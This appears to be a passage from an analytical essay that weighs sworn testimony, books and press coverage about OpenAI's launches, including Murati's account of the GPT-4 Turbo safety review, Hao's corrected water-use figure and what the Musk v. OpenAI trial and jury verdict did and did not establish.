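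These claims are more useful than a general complaint about pressure because documents could disprove them. The safety board either recorded an approval or did not, and even a small trial with users in India counts as a launch. If Hagey is right, a required review did not happen and the chief executive gave the directors false information. But neither episode includes a warning about what GPT-4 might do. The account of the hallway scene must have come from the director or the employee, so later articles that repeat it probably add no new witness.

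Ten months before either book appeared, the *Washington Post* reported that GPT-4o's testing was compressed into a week, so the books' accounts of it add evidence only where they draw on a new witness or document.

### Two passages put to a witness

In October 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit asked Ilya Sutskever under oath whether part of Hagey's reporting was true. Readers almost never get to see the subject of an inside story questioned this way. Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had pressed for Altman's dismissal in 2023. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read him passages from the *Journal* article.

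She began with the statement that Sutskever "had been waiting for a moment when the board dynamics would allow" Altman's replacement. He said this was correct. He explained that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which a series of departures had brought about. He had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not been feasible for most of that time.

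Eddy then read Sutskever a passage in which Hagey wrote that the staff's reaction to the dismissal astounded him because he had expected employees to cheer. "I had not expected them to cheer," he said, adding that he had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

Sutskever also testified that he had never spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. Both passages describe his thinking, so she must have got the information from other people or from documents. The first was right in substance and was hard to guess, since someone waiting for the right moment to remove his boss tells very few people. Whoever told Hagey was close to Sutskever or had heard from someone who was.

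The second passage seems to contain the kind of mistake that storytelling encourages. If Sutskever expected staff to be indifferent and they revolted, he would have looked astonished, and a colleague describing this a year later could easily have exaggerated what he had expected. Or he may have told someone in November 2023 that staff would be pleased, and two years later have forgotten it or preferred not to remember it. His denial is better evidence than an outsider's guess, but it still depends on his memory.

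Two passages are a tiny sample, and a lawyer picked them for her own purposes. Eddy seems to have wanted to show that Sutskever had long been after Altman's job and had misjudged the staff, which gave her no reason to choose lines that would test Hagey fairly. The passages are still relevant to accounts of launches, because authors often make similar claims about a person's mind, such as "The executive knew the tests were incomplete" or "she had stopped listening to the safety team", without saying who supplied them. Such a claim can be accurate even when the person never talked to the author, as the first passage was. The emotional colouring is most likely to be wrong, and readers often rely on it to decide whether an executive weighed a warning or brushed it aside.

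### A number that was a thousand times too big

The best-known error in either book concerns a data centre's water use, not a launch. Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's population of about 88,000. She repeated the comparison to Hendrix in May 2025. Andy Masley, a blogger who heads an effective altruism organisation in Washington, challenged it in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (2025). Hao sent him material in reply, and he concluded on November 17 that it confirmed his criticism. Undark (2025), republishing a WIRED story, reported that she acknowledged the error on Twitter that month.

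In December, Hao (2025) published a full explanation. The Chilean government document she used for the town's water use had labelled cubic metres as litres, which made the figures a thousand times too small. Under Google's environmental report, the data centre could use up to 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. Residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The data centre could use about 1.05 times as much water as the town, and the new text says only that it could use more.

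Simple division would have caught the mistake. If the document had been right, each resident would have used about 58 litres of water a year, less than a glass a day. The corrected figure is about 159 litres per resident a day, which is normal for someone whose home has a shower and a washing machine. Hao accepted the criticism that she should have checked whether the number made sense.

Masley and Hao both accept the thousandfold error, but they still disagree about how to estimate the data centre's water use. Masley estimates that it would use about 0.22 times as much water as the town, which makes the original claim wrong by a factor of about 4,500. Critics want to discount the 169 litres because it is the most the company could draw. Hao replied that there is no agreed discount for an unbuilt data centre, and that operators can ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. She also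 changed a second passage, in which she had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The researchers she relied on had estimated the water that AI would withdraw, some of which returns to its source.

Later accounts have also distorted the correction. A July 2026 podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) is described in its summary as explaining why a bestselling book "overestimated AI's water use by one thousand times", but the error concerned one proposed data centre. Engineering Ethics Blog (2026) went further, writing that the book "contains numerous factual errors", but it relied largely on Masley, whose criticisms concern water.

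The error should lower a reader's trust in what Hao writes about OpenAI's launches, but not nearly enough to dismiss the other chapters. A reader might think it 80% likely that she is a careful author, and might give a careful author a 50% chance of making at least one mistake this bad in a 400-page book, against 90% for a careless one. The mistake is then 1.8 times as likely if she is careless, so the reader's confidence that she is careful should fall from 80% to about 69%.

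Hao made the mistake by trusting a document that fitted her argument without testing it against common sense. The same habit could lead her to accept a former employee's inaccurate account of a meeting because it sounded right. But the specific error, a wrong unit in a foreign government's table, has no equivalent in an interview about who objected to GPT-4. An outsider like Masley also could not correct the chapters on OpenAI in the same way, because the evidence is in private messages and people's memories. The lack of similar corrections to those chapters is therefore not proof that they are more accurate.

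Her response to the mistake counts in her favour. She named the reader who found it, published the arithmetic and the faulty document, and sent her publisher new wording. Praise from reviewers is less informative about accuracy. Penguin Random House quotes Tim Wu calling the book "excellent and deeply reported" in the *New York Times*, but he could be right about the reporting without having checked the water use of a Chilean town.

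### The New Yorker's investigation

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?", a 16,000-word article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who discussed it on a podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). Farrow said he had worked on it for a year and a half. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that the two interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed internal memos that Farrow described as never before disclosed, and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's.

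Memos about Altman's conduct are the main advance on the books. Staff members including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who later left to start their own AI companies, had compiled them. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reported that Farrow and Marantz described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Staff wrote the memos at the time, so readers don't have to rely on what people remember now.

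Sutskever's deposition shows that such a memo can be selective. In autumn 2023 he sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page document, at their request, when he already believed that they should dismiss Altman, and he chose evidence to support that view. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati. They are still good evidence of what people wrote, but Murati had decided which messages he would see.

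Other parts of the memo rested on weaker evidence than screenshots. Sutskever wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran, for creating chaos and setting people against one another. Under questioning, he said he had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The claim had passed through three people at OpenAI, none of whom is shown to have seen the events at Y Combinator. The memo is firsthand evidence of what Sutskever believed in 2023, but for this claim it is at best thirdhand evidence of what Altman did.

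Hagey had already written about Sutskever's evidence in 2025, and lawyers had read parts of the memo aloud at his deposition before the *New Yorker* article appeared. When the same allegation appears in her work, the court record and the magazine, all three versions may trace back to Murati, so a reader could mistake one person's account for the findings of three investigations.

The article is also about Altman's honesty, and launches are only part of that subject. Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020, so the notes he kept there cannot be firsthand evidence about ChatGPT or GPT-4, which came out later. They could still be indirect evidence, because if Altman misled colleagues in 2020, he is somewhat more likely to have misled directors about a safety review in 2022. But someone can mislead colleagues about jobs and titles yet report test results accurately, and an account of Altman's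 character cannot replace the approval records of the Deployment Safety Board.

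## How many witnesses stand behind the GPT-4 Turbo story?

Accounts of OpenAI's safety reviews often repeat Murati's accusation that Altman misled her by saying the company's lawyers had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was preparing in 2023. Sutskever included the episode in his memo to the directors that autumn. Hagey covered it in her *Journal* article in 2025, the *New Yorker* included it in April 2026, and a jury heard Murati's own account a month later.

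There may be only one source for what Altman said to Murati, even though the story appears in four versions.

### Who could know what

The accusation combines three facts, and a different group of people can confirm each one. Altman and Murati know what he told her. Altman and the lawyers know what the lawyers had told him. The DSB's members know whether they reviewed the model.

Murati heard Altman's remark herself, but she knows the lawyers' view only from asking one of them, Jason Kwon. Since the DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have discussed whether a new version needed another review. Altman may have invented their opinion, or heard a lawyer thinking aloud and reported it as a decision.

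| Version | How the teller learned of it | Adds a firsthand witness to Altman's remark? |
|---|---|---|
| Murati's screenshots, 2023 | Her own work messages, and possibly other people's | Yes, Murati |
| Sutskever's memo, 2023 | From Murati | No |
| The directors, 2023 | From the memo, and probably from Murati directly | No |
| Hagey's article, 2025 | Unknown; Sutskever testified that he did not speak to her for it | Unknown |
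| *New Yorker* article, 2026 | Internal memos and interviews | Unknown |
| Murati's deposition, played in court in 2026 | Her own memory | No, but she now spoke under oath |

### From Murati to Sutskever to the board

Sutskever titled his section on the episode "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". At his deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asked him how he knew. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he agreed that all the screenshots in the section had come from Murati. He had never spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo. When Eddy asked whether Kwon's discussions with Altman had disturbed Kwon, Sutskever replied that he had heard this from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB.

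Eddy then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," Sutskever said. He had thought he knew, but only secondhand. He had accused Altman of lying about a review without knowing whether it had taken place or whether Altman opposed it.

Sutskever did not take the accusation back when Eddy questioned him. He said he had learned no facts that changed his view, but had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters. When she asked whether relying on secondhand knowledge had been a mistake, he said it could be very useful but was "an invitation for further investigation". These answers weaken the memo as evidence, because Sutskever, its author, could not vouch for this part of it, but they do not weaken Murati's account, which he had no means of contradicting.

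There is little sign that anyone investigated further before the board dismissed Altman. In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to certain colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He testified that he had not discussed this with the other directors and did not know whether anyone had followed it up. The memo also described meetings between Murati and Altman that a colleague, Diane Yoon, had attended, but Sutskever never spoke to Yoon about them. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him. The other directors may have made inquiries that he did not hear about.

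Sutskever also kept the memo from Altman, because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him disappear. He may have been right, but the secrecy meant Altman, the other party to the conversation with Murati, could not challenge her account before the directors read the memo. Sutskever testified that the process leading to the dismissal was rushed, which he attributed to the board's inexperience.

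The value of the screenshots as evidence depends on who wrote the messages in them, which Eddy did not ask. If one contains Kwon's own words about what he had or had not told Altman, Kwon is a second witness to the lawyers' opinion, even though Murati chose the screenshot and Sutskever passed it on. Kwon could easily have exposed a forgery. If the screenshots contain only Murati's description of what Kwon said, they date her account to 2023 but add no second witness. Neither kind of message would be firsthand evidence of Altman's remark to Murati unless Altman made or repeated it in writing.

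The directors also heard from Murati directly. Isaac (2024), a *New York Times* reporter, posted in March 2024 that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before his dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). On November 16, 2023, Toner, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley signed the document dismissing him.

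The four signatures do not represent four witnesses to the GPT-4 Turbo episode, because the directors had not heard Altman's remark themselves. If they heard about it in the memo and again from Murati, both accounts came from the same person. Their belief is still some evidence, because they knew both Murati and Altman and could judge which of them was more credible.

The dismissal rested on more than this episode. Fortune (2024) quoted Toner as saying that "after years of this kind of thing" the four directors could no longer believe what Altman told them. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. His testimony makes Murati's account more believable, since someone who tells two colleagues different things about one subject may do so about another. It is not evidence of what Altman said about the DSB.

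Musk's lawyers relied on the wider pattern at trial, citing testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner, among others, to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). All three can speak from their own dealings with Altman about whether he was generally honest with colleagues. But Sutskever knew only what Murati had told him about GPT-4 Turbo, and Toner's knowledge of it probably came from Murati too.

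### Murati under oath

On May 6, 2026, the court played a video of Murati's deposition. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth about the legal department's decision, and Murati answered "No." Many later accounts rely on The Verge's report, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026).

She said that after speaking with Altman she had checked with Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel. She said there was a "misalignment" between the two men and that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB.

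Peters did not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* took the testimony from The Verge and the name GPT-4 Turbo from the *New Yorker*. The identification is almost certainly right. Eddy referred to "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever about the memo's section on Murati, Kwon and the DSB, and the same three people are unlikely to have had the same disagreement about a different model.

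Murati's testimony adds no new witness, but it is much better evidence than the earlier versions because she gave it under oath. She is also unlikely to have invented the episode to help Musk, because Sutskever had her screenshots in 2023, before Musk filed the lawsuit in 2024.

Field saw a problem with Murati as a witness. After supplying much of the material against Altman, she worked for his return and was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to quit unless the board backed down. Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" of the directors after they dismissed Altman, and seemed uninterested in telling her own team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. At trial Murati stood by her criticisms of Altman but also criticised the board's decision, which she said had put OpenAI at "catastrophic risk of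 falling apart".

Her change of side is poor evidence that the GPT-4 Turbo episode never happened, because a manager can believe that her boss told her something false and still think that sacking him would wreck the company. It does suggest that she did not think the episode justified removing him. She described her criticism as "completely management related", and said she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and not undermine her work. It was Sutskever who put the word "lying" in the memo's heading.

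### A lie or a muddle?

Murati's "No" is close to an accusation of lying, because she was asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. Her account of the conversation with Kwon is less conclusive. If the two men were saying different things, Altman may have made up the lawyers' decision, misunderstood Kwon, or relied on another lawyer, or Kwon may have been more cautious with Murati than with Altman.

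Eddy asked Sutskever if he was sure Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. She may only have been correcting a detail in the memo. But if someone else was giving Altman legal advice by then, Kwon's disagreement would be weaker evidence that Altman had invented the decision.

Murati had complained about Altman's conflicting messages before. In a document dated September 30, 2022, she wrote that he often told her the company was moving too slowly, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She asked him to use official channels and to come to her when he was unsure. Field reported that she apparently shared the document with him. Her complaints could describe a chief executive who speaks before checking, or one who says whatever will get a project moving. At trial, according to Khaleej Times, Murati said Altman had sometimes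 been deceptive with her and others.

Murati's sworn testimony establishes only that Altman's remark about the lawyers did not match what Kwon told her. A reader could reasonably think that Altman lied. The remark was specific, and it was convenient for him because he wanted products out quickly and a decision by the legal department would have ended any argument about whether to send the model for review. But to show that he knew the remark was false, someone would need to establish what the lawyers had told him before he made it.

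### How the review dropped out of the story

Murati's statement that she made sure the review took place is the most important part of her testimony for anyone asking whether OpenAI ignored a warning, and it is the part other writers most often left out. Harrison Dupré, who relied on Peters' report, wrote that Altman had falsely claimed the lawyers would let the company "leapfrog over certain safety protocols", but didn't mention the review that followed. Each sentence is defensible, but a reader would probably conclude that OpenAI had skipped the review.

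KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, a French report that credits Gizmodo, is further removed from the witness and contains more changes. It also omits the review. It uses the name GPT-4 Turbo in describing Murati's deposition testimony, although Peters had not reported her using it. It lists her warning that OpenAI might fall apart among her criticisms of Altman, but she had aimed it at the board that dismissed him.

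Automated summaries can make a single account look like several. Lenz, an automated fact-checking website, lists at least ten sources for this claim. At least two of them, including Peters' article, report the same deposition. According to the summary of the other, Murati verified with Kwon that Altman's statement "was false". Murati herself said that the two men's accounts differed, which leaves room for a misunderstanding.

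The biggest change came from Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, the day after the jury saw the video. He was questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on how nonprofits should behave. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo asked Schizer to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that none was required. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

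Schizer did not witness any launch. His answer shows how he thinks a board should react if the premise of Molo's question is true, and Murati's testimony contradicts the part of that premise about an unreviewed release. Molo may have had other evidence. The reporter may also have shortened a more careful question, and he called the model "ChatGPT-4 Turbo", a name OpenAI did not use. Only the trial transcript can show exactly what Molo asked.

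Molo may also have combined two episodes, because OpenAI's critics do have an example of a model reaching users without review. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified on the same day as Schizer that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) covers the Indian test but not GPT-4 Turbo, and quotes Schizer as saying that if something needs a safety review, "it needs to happen". The Mendocino Voice's report of the same day gives Schizer's opinion on GPT-4 Turbo and does not mention India.

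Neither article reports a witness saying that OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review, but someone who read both could easily conclude that it did, because the two episodes each involve a version of GPT-4, the DSB and a board that felt misled. The model in the Indian case reached users before the review, whereas Murati says she stopped that from happening with GPT-4 Turbo.

### Altman and Kwon

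Altman and Kwon could add the most to Murati's account, but Peters included no reply from either man about the episode. He did quote Altman, who was asked why the directors had lost trust in him and said they would be better placed to answer.

Molo asked Altman on May 12 whether people who had done business with him had called him deceptive and a liar, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." DW reports that Molo also cited seven former OpenAI officials who said that Altman was not trustworthy. This is substantial evidence about his reputation among former colleagues, but the officials are not seven witnesses to the GPT-4 Turbo conversation, and Altman's reply does not settle what he told Murati.

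Kwon's account would be especially useful because he knows what he told both of them. He still works for Altman, as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so it would be very hard to dismiss a statement from him that he had never excused the model. If he said that he had given Altman that impression, readers would want to see messages from 2023 that supported him.

Eddy's questions hint at OpenAI's position, though a lawyer's question is not evidence. She asked Sutskever whether he knew that GPT-4 Turbo "actually went through the DSB", and whether Altman had supported or opposed it. A lawyer would probably not raise either subject if she expected the records to embarrass her client. Her first question also fits Murati's testimony that the review happened.

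### What a reader can believe

A reader can be fairly confident that Altman told Murati something about the lawyers that did not match what Kwon told her. Murati is the only firsthand witness, but she gave Sutskever supporting screenshots at the time and later repeated her account under oath. It also fits what other colleagues say about Altman. The *New Yorker* and the many news reports add little evidence unless their reporters obtained Kwon's account separately or saw messages that were not in the memo.

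The claim that OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review has much less support. The only version of it here comes from a lawyer's hypothetical question, and Murati, the best witness against Altman, testified that the review took place. That testimony also depends on her word, and it makes her look diligent. But DSB reviews involved Microsoft as well as OpenAI, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. Anyone who accepts Murati's testimony that Altman made a false statement needs a good reason to reject her account of the review.

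The episode gives very little support to the five claims inside "they ignored the warnings". As Peters reports it, Murati's objection was that the model should go through the usual process, and she describes no danger in GPT-4 Turbo in her quoted answers. She also had enough authority to act on the objection herself. If Altman was trying to avoid the review, he failed because Murati, his chief technology officer, checked with the lawyer.

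That would still be serious for OpenAI's directors, who depended on Altman for accurate information. A review process is fragile if it works only when a senior executive doubts the chief executive's word. But that is a different failing from releasing a model over reviewers' objections. The DSB's records could show when it examined GPT-4 Turbo, how thoroughly, and whether it asked for changes before the launch.

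## What do lawsuits put on the record?

OpenAI has the records that would settle the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, and a court can make the company hand them over, but a reporter cannot. In a US civil case, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath. Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure produced a good deal of sworn evidence about launches. Journalists tend to call everything from a lawsuit "court documents", whether it is a lawyer's accusation, an old email or a judge's ruling.

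### The complaint

A case begins when the plaintiff's lawyers file a complaint. A judge can punish them for making things up, but they may include what their client only suspects, often with the phrase "on information and belief". In California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are, the law protects them from a libel claim over what they write in the complaint. The law also protects a newspaper that reports the complaint fairly, so a story about a complaint doesn't mean the reporter checked the allegations.

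The defendant can then ask the judge to dismiss the case. At this stage the judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides whether they would break the law. The ruling therefore doesn't show whether the allegations are true, even if the judge lets the case continue.

Coverage of a separate suit by xAI, Musk's AI company, shows how easily reports blur the difference between alleging something and proving it. On June 15, 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take the secrets. A photo caption in the same article says xAI failed "to prove" this, although the case was dismissed before xAI had to prove anything. OpenAI later asked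 for $1 million in legal fees, and a judge refused on September 30. According to Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026), the allegations had fallen short but were not "objectively specious".

Plaintiffs can also drop claims before trial. Musk's complaint of November 2024 contained 26 counts, and only two went to trial, according to Mediafax's *Musk renunță la acuzațiile de fraudă în procesul cu OpenAI*, a Romanian report that cites Bloomberg. He dropped the fraud claims days before jury selection, and the judge allowed it to simplify the case. A plaintiff may drop a claim because it is weak or because it is hard to explain to a jury, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about whether the fraud claims were true. It also meant that the jury would not have to decide whether Altman had defrauded Musk.

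### Documents from the other side

If a lawsuit isn't dismissed, it enters discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests, including embarrassing ones. The lawyers then choose which documents to submit to the court as exhibits. Most of these are good evidence because their writers were addressing colleagues and didn't expect a jury to read them.

An authentic exhibit can still mislead when it is read out of context. In November 2023, in the days after the board removed him, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad." Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported that the exchange inspired countless internet memes. Murati was describing a corporate crisis, but a reader who sees her reply beside a story about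 AI safety could mistake it for a judgment on a model.

The evidence lawyers choose to present also depends on what they have to prove. Musk had to show that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers to keep to that. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to WTOP News' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). Musk's side therefore had much more reason to show what directors had been told about launches than what testers had found in the models. If the trial produced no damning test result, that is very weak evidence that none exists.

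A company may also withhold confidential communications with its lawyers. This could matter a lot for GPT-4 Turbo, because any messages in which Kwon told Altman whether the model needed a review may count as legal advice.

### Depositions and the launch of ChatGPT

The other side's lawyers attend a deposition, and either side may later play parts of the recording in court. The lawyers' questions can force a witness to correct a claim he has repeated for years. Musk had said he gave OpenAI about $100 million. In his September 2025 deposition he said he "was mistaken", The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026) reported, and his amended complaint puts the figure nearer $44.8 million.

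The most quoted testimony about a launch came from Helen Toner. In a video shown to jurors on May 6, 2026, she said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media rather than from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said. Toner had already said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors found out on Twitter, but this time she was under oath, so she could have been prosecuted for lying, and OpenAI's lawyers could question her.

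She knows firsthand how she learned of the launch, but she can be less sure how the other directors did. "The board" cannot mean every director, since Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever were on it at the time and also ran the company. Her claim is best read as being about the directors who did not work at OpenAI.

Read that way, her testimony helps establish when the board raised a concern that Shivon Zilis described. Zilis testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the board. Directors who learned about ChatGPT from Twitter cannot have objected to it beforehand, so they almost certainly voiced this concern after the launch. It was a complaint about how Altman treated the board, and nobody overrode it to release ChatGPT.

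OpenAI's leaders may also have thought there was little to report. They expected a "low-key research preview", and developers could already use closely related models. Schizer, Musk's paid expert, told the jury that a board oversees an organisation's officers and does not manage the organisation, according to Piedmont Exedra. That would mean a chief executive need not clear every product with the board. But Schizer also said that failing to give the board complete and reliable information would be unacceptable. ChatGPT turned out to be the most important product OpenAI had released, so the omission looks far worse now than it could have in November 2022, when nobody at the company expected the product to reach so many people.

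Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in her video deposition that OpenAI's structure worked only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that by 2023 the directors had stopped relying on Altman to do so. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. That is firsthand evidence of her distrust. She also described reports the board had received of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty and, after his dismissal, of him and Brockman telephoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup". That testimony was secondhand, and people who witnessed the events would have to confirm it.

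Asked on the stand about testimony that depicted him as dishonest, Altman said he disagreed with it and added, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." An honest executive and a dishonest one would both say this, so it is almost no evidence either way. A claim that he had told a particular director about ChatGPT on a particular day would have been much more useful, because emails and the director's memory could have confirmed or refuted it.

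### What cross-examination adds

At trial, the lawyer who called a witness asks questions first and the opposing lawyer follows. Answers to the opposing lawyer are often more informative, because a witness usually gains nothing by conceding a point to the other side.

Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for more powerful AI. She said the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that she left after it dissolved her team. Two of her answers under cross-examination were less helpful to Musk. She acknowledged that OpenAI needed enormous computing power to develop commercial products, though she maintained that this power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She also agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

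Campbell's concession embarrassed Musk, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. She had worked at OpenAI but not at xAI, so she knew only OpenAI from the inside. OpenAI could also be more careful than xAI and still have overridden its own staff. The concession is more useful for judging Campbell's reliability, because a witness who says something awkward for the side that called her is less likely to be slanting the rest of her testimony. Her account of the GPT-4 test in India, the part of her testimony that concerned a particular launch, therefore deserves somewhat more trust.

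Most people will know Campbell's testimony only through news reports, which can contain small errors. Piedmont Exedra reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that her team would be disbanded, along with the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. But OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024. Either she or the reporter conflated the two events, and only the transcript could show which.

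William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, showed how little Musk himself knew about launches by asking him about OpenAI's safety procedures. According to LiFO's *Μασκ vs OpenAI*, a Greek account of the exchange, Musk answered that a company seeking profit could not be safe and, when Savitt pressed him about a "safety card", mockingly asked why it should be a card. The term loosely refers to the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, so anything he alleges about launches since he left must come from other people or documents.

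Expert witnesses are no closer to the events. Musk's side paid Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, $5,000 an hour and Schizer $1,500 an hour. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 so far, for 200 to 250 hours of work. They gave opinions on AI's dangers and on how boards should behave. The lawyers supplied the facts that Schizer had to assume, including that GPT-4 Turbo had not been reviewed.

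Judges can also strike testimony from the record. Altman told the jury that Musk had tried to kill OpenAI's charity, "I guess twice". Musk's lawyer objected and the judge struck the remark. Jurors had to disregard it, but the public can still read it in Ortutay and O'Brien's report for the Associated Press.

### A verdict about dates

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jurors "didn't make it past the first question on the verdict form", according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026), so the verdict did not clear OpenAI, though many people thought it had.

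The first question on the verdict form was whether the time limit barred Musk's claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, meaning a binding commitment to use assets for a charitable purpose. The jurors answered yes, and also found that his claim of unjust enrichment was too late. Under the form's instructions they then had to stop, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so failed automatically because it depended on the breach claim. The jurors also never considered OpenAI's argument that Musk should lose because he had behaved badly by trying to poach its staff, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

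Before the trial, Judge Gonzalez Rogers had limited the jury to an advisory role. Musk wanted remedies that US law leaves to a judge, such as undoing a corporate restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's answer at once and confirmed it in a written order on May 20. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot".

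Musk's suit against OpenAI was filed too late, but the judge held a full trial because the two sides disagreed about facts, as the reporter Gerrit De Vynck explained in PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. This helped anyone interested in OpenAI's launches, because Toner, McCauley, Murati and Campbell would never have appeared before a jury if the judge had been able to rule on the time limit from written filings alone.

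The verdict in Musk's case against OpenAI cannot be evidence about how the company handled its launches. Musk had sued in time only if he was harmed after a cut-off date, which was August 2021, August 2022 or November 2021 depending on the claim, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jurors found that any harm to him had come earlier. ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, after all three dates, so the finding did not depend on how OpenAI handled that launch or any later one.

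Several reports nonetheless said the jury found OpenAI and Altman "not liable", which is legally correct but which many readers will take to mean "did nothing wrong". Each side also encouraged its own misreading, although the jury had agreed with neither on the substance. Musk wrote that nobody following the case in detail could doubt that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", and that the only question was when. Savitt said the jury had quickly recognised the suit as an after-the-fact contrivance.

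### The appeal

On the day he lost, Musk promised to appeal. He could not appeal immediately, because a party can normally appeal only when the court has finished the whole case, and Gonzalez Rogers had held back other claims for a second phase. On May 19 his lawyers asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had already rejected, which federal rules allow if there is no good reason to wait. Mondaq's account, the latest of the case, runs into August 2026 and reports neither a ruling on that request nor a notice of appeal.

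xAI has appealed its trade-secret case to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. That case is about the former engineer and has no bearing on the charity claims, though some readers have mistaken it for an appeal of those claims.

If Musk's appeal goes ahead, he will have to challenge the judge's own finding of fact. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law that the advisory verdict has "no standing" with the higher court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026). Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and if this court did, the parties would still have to argue over whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

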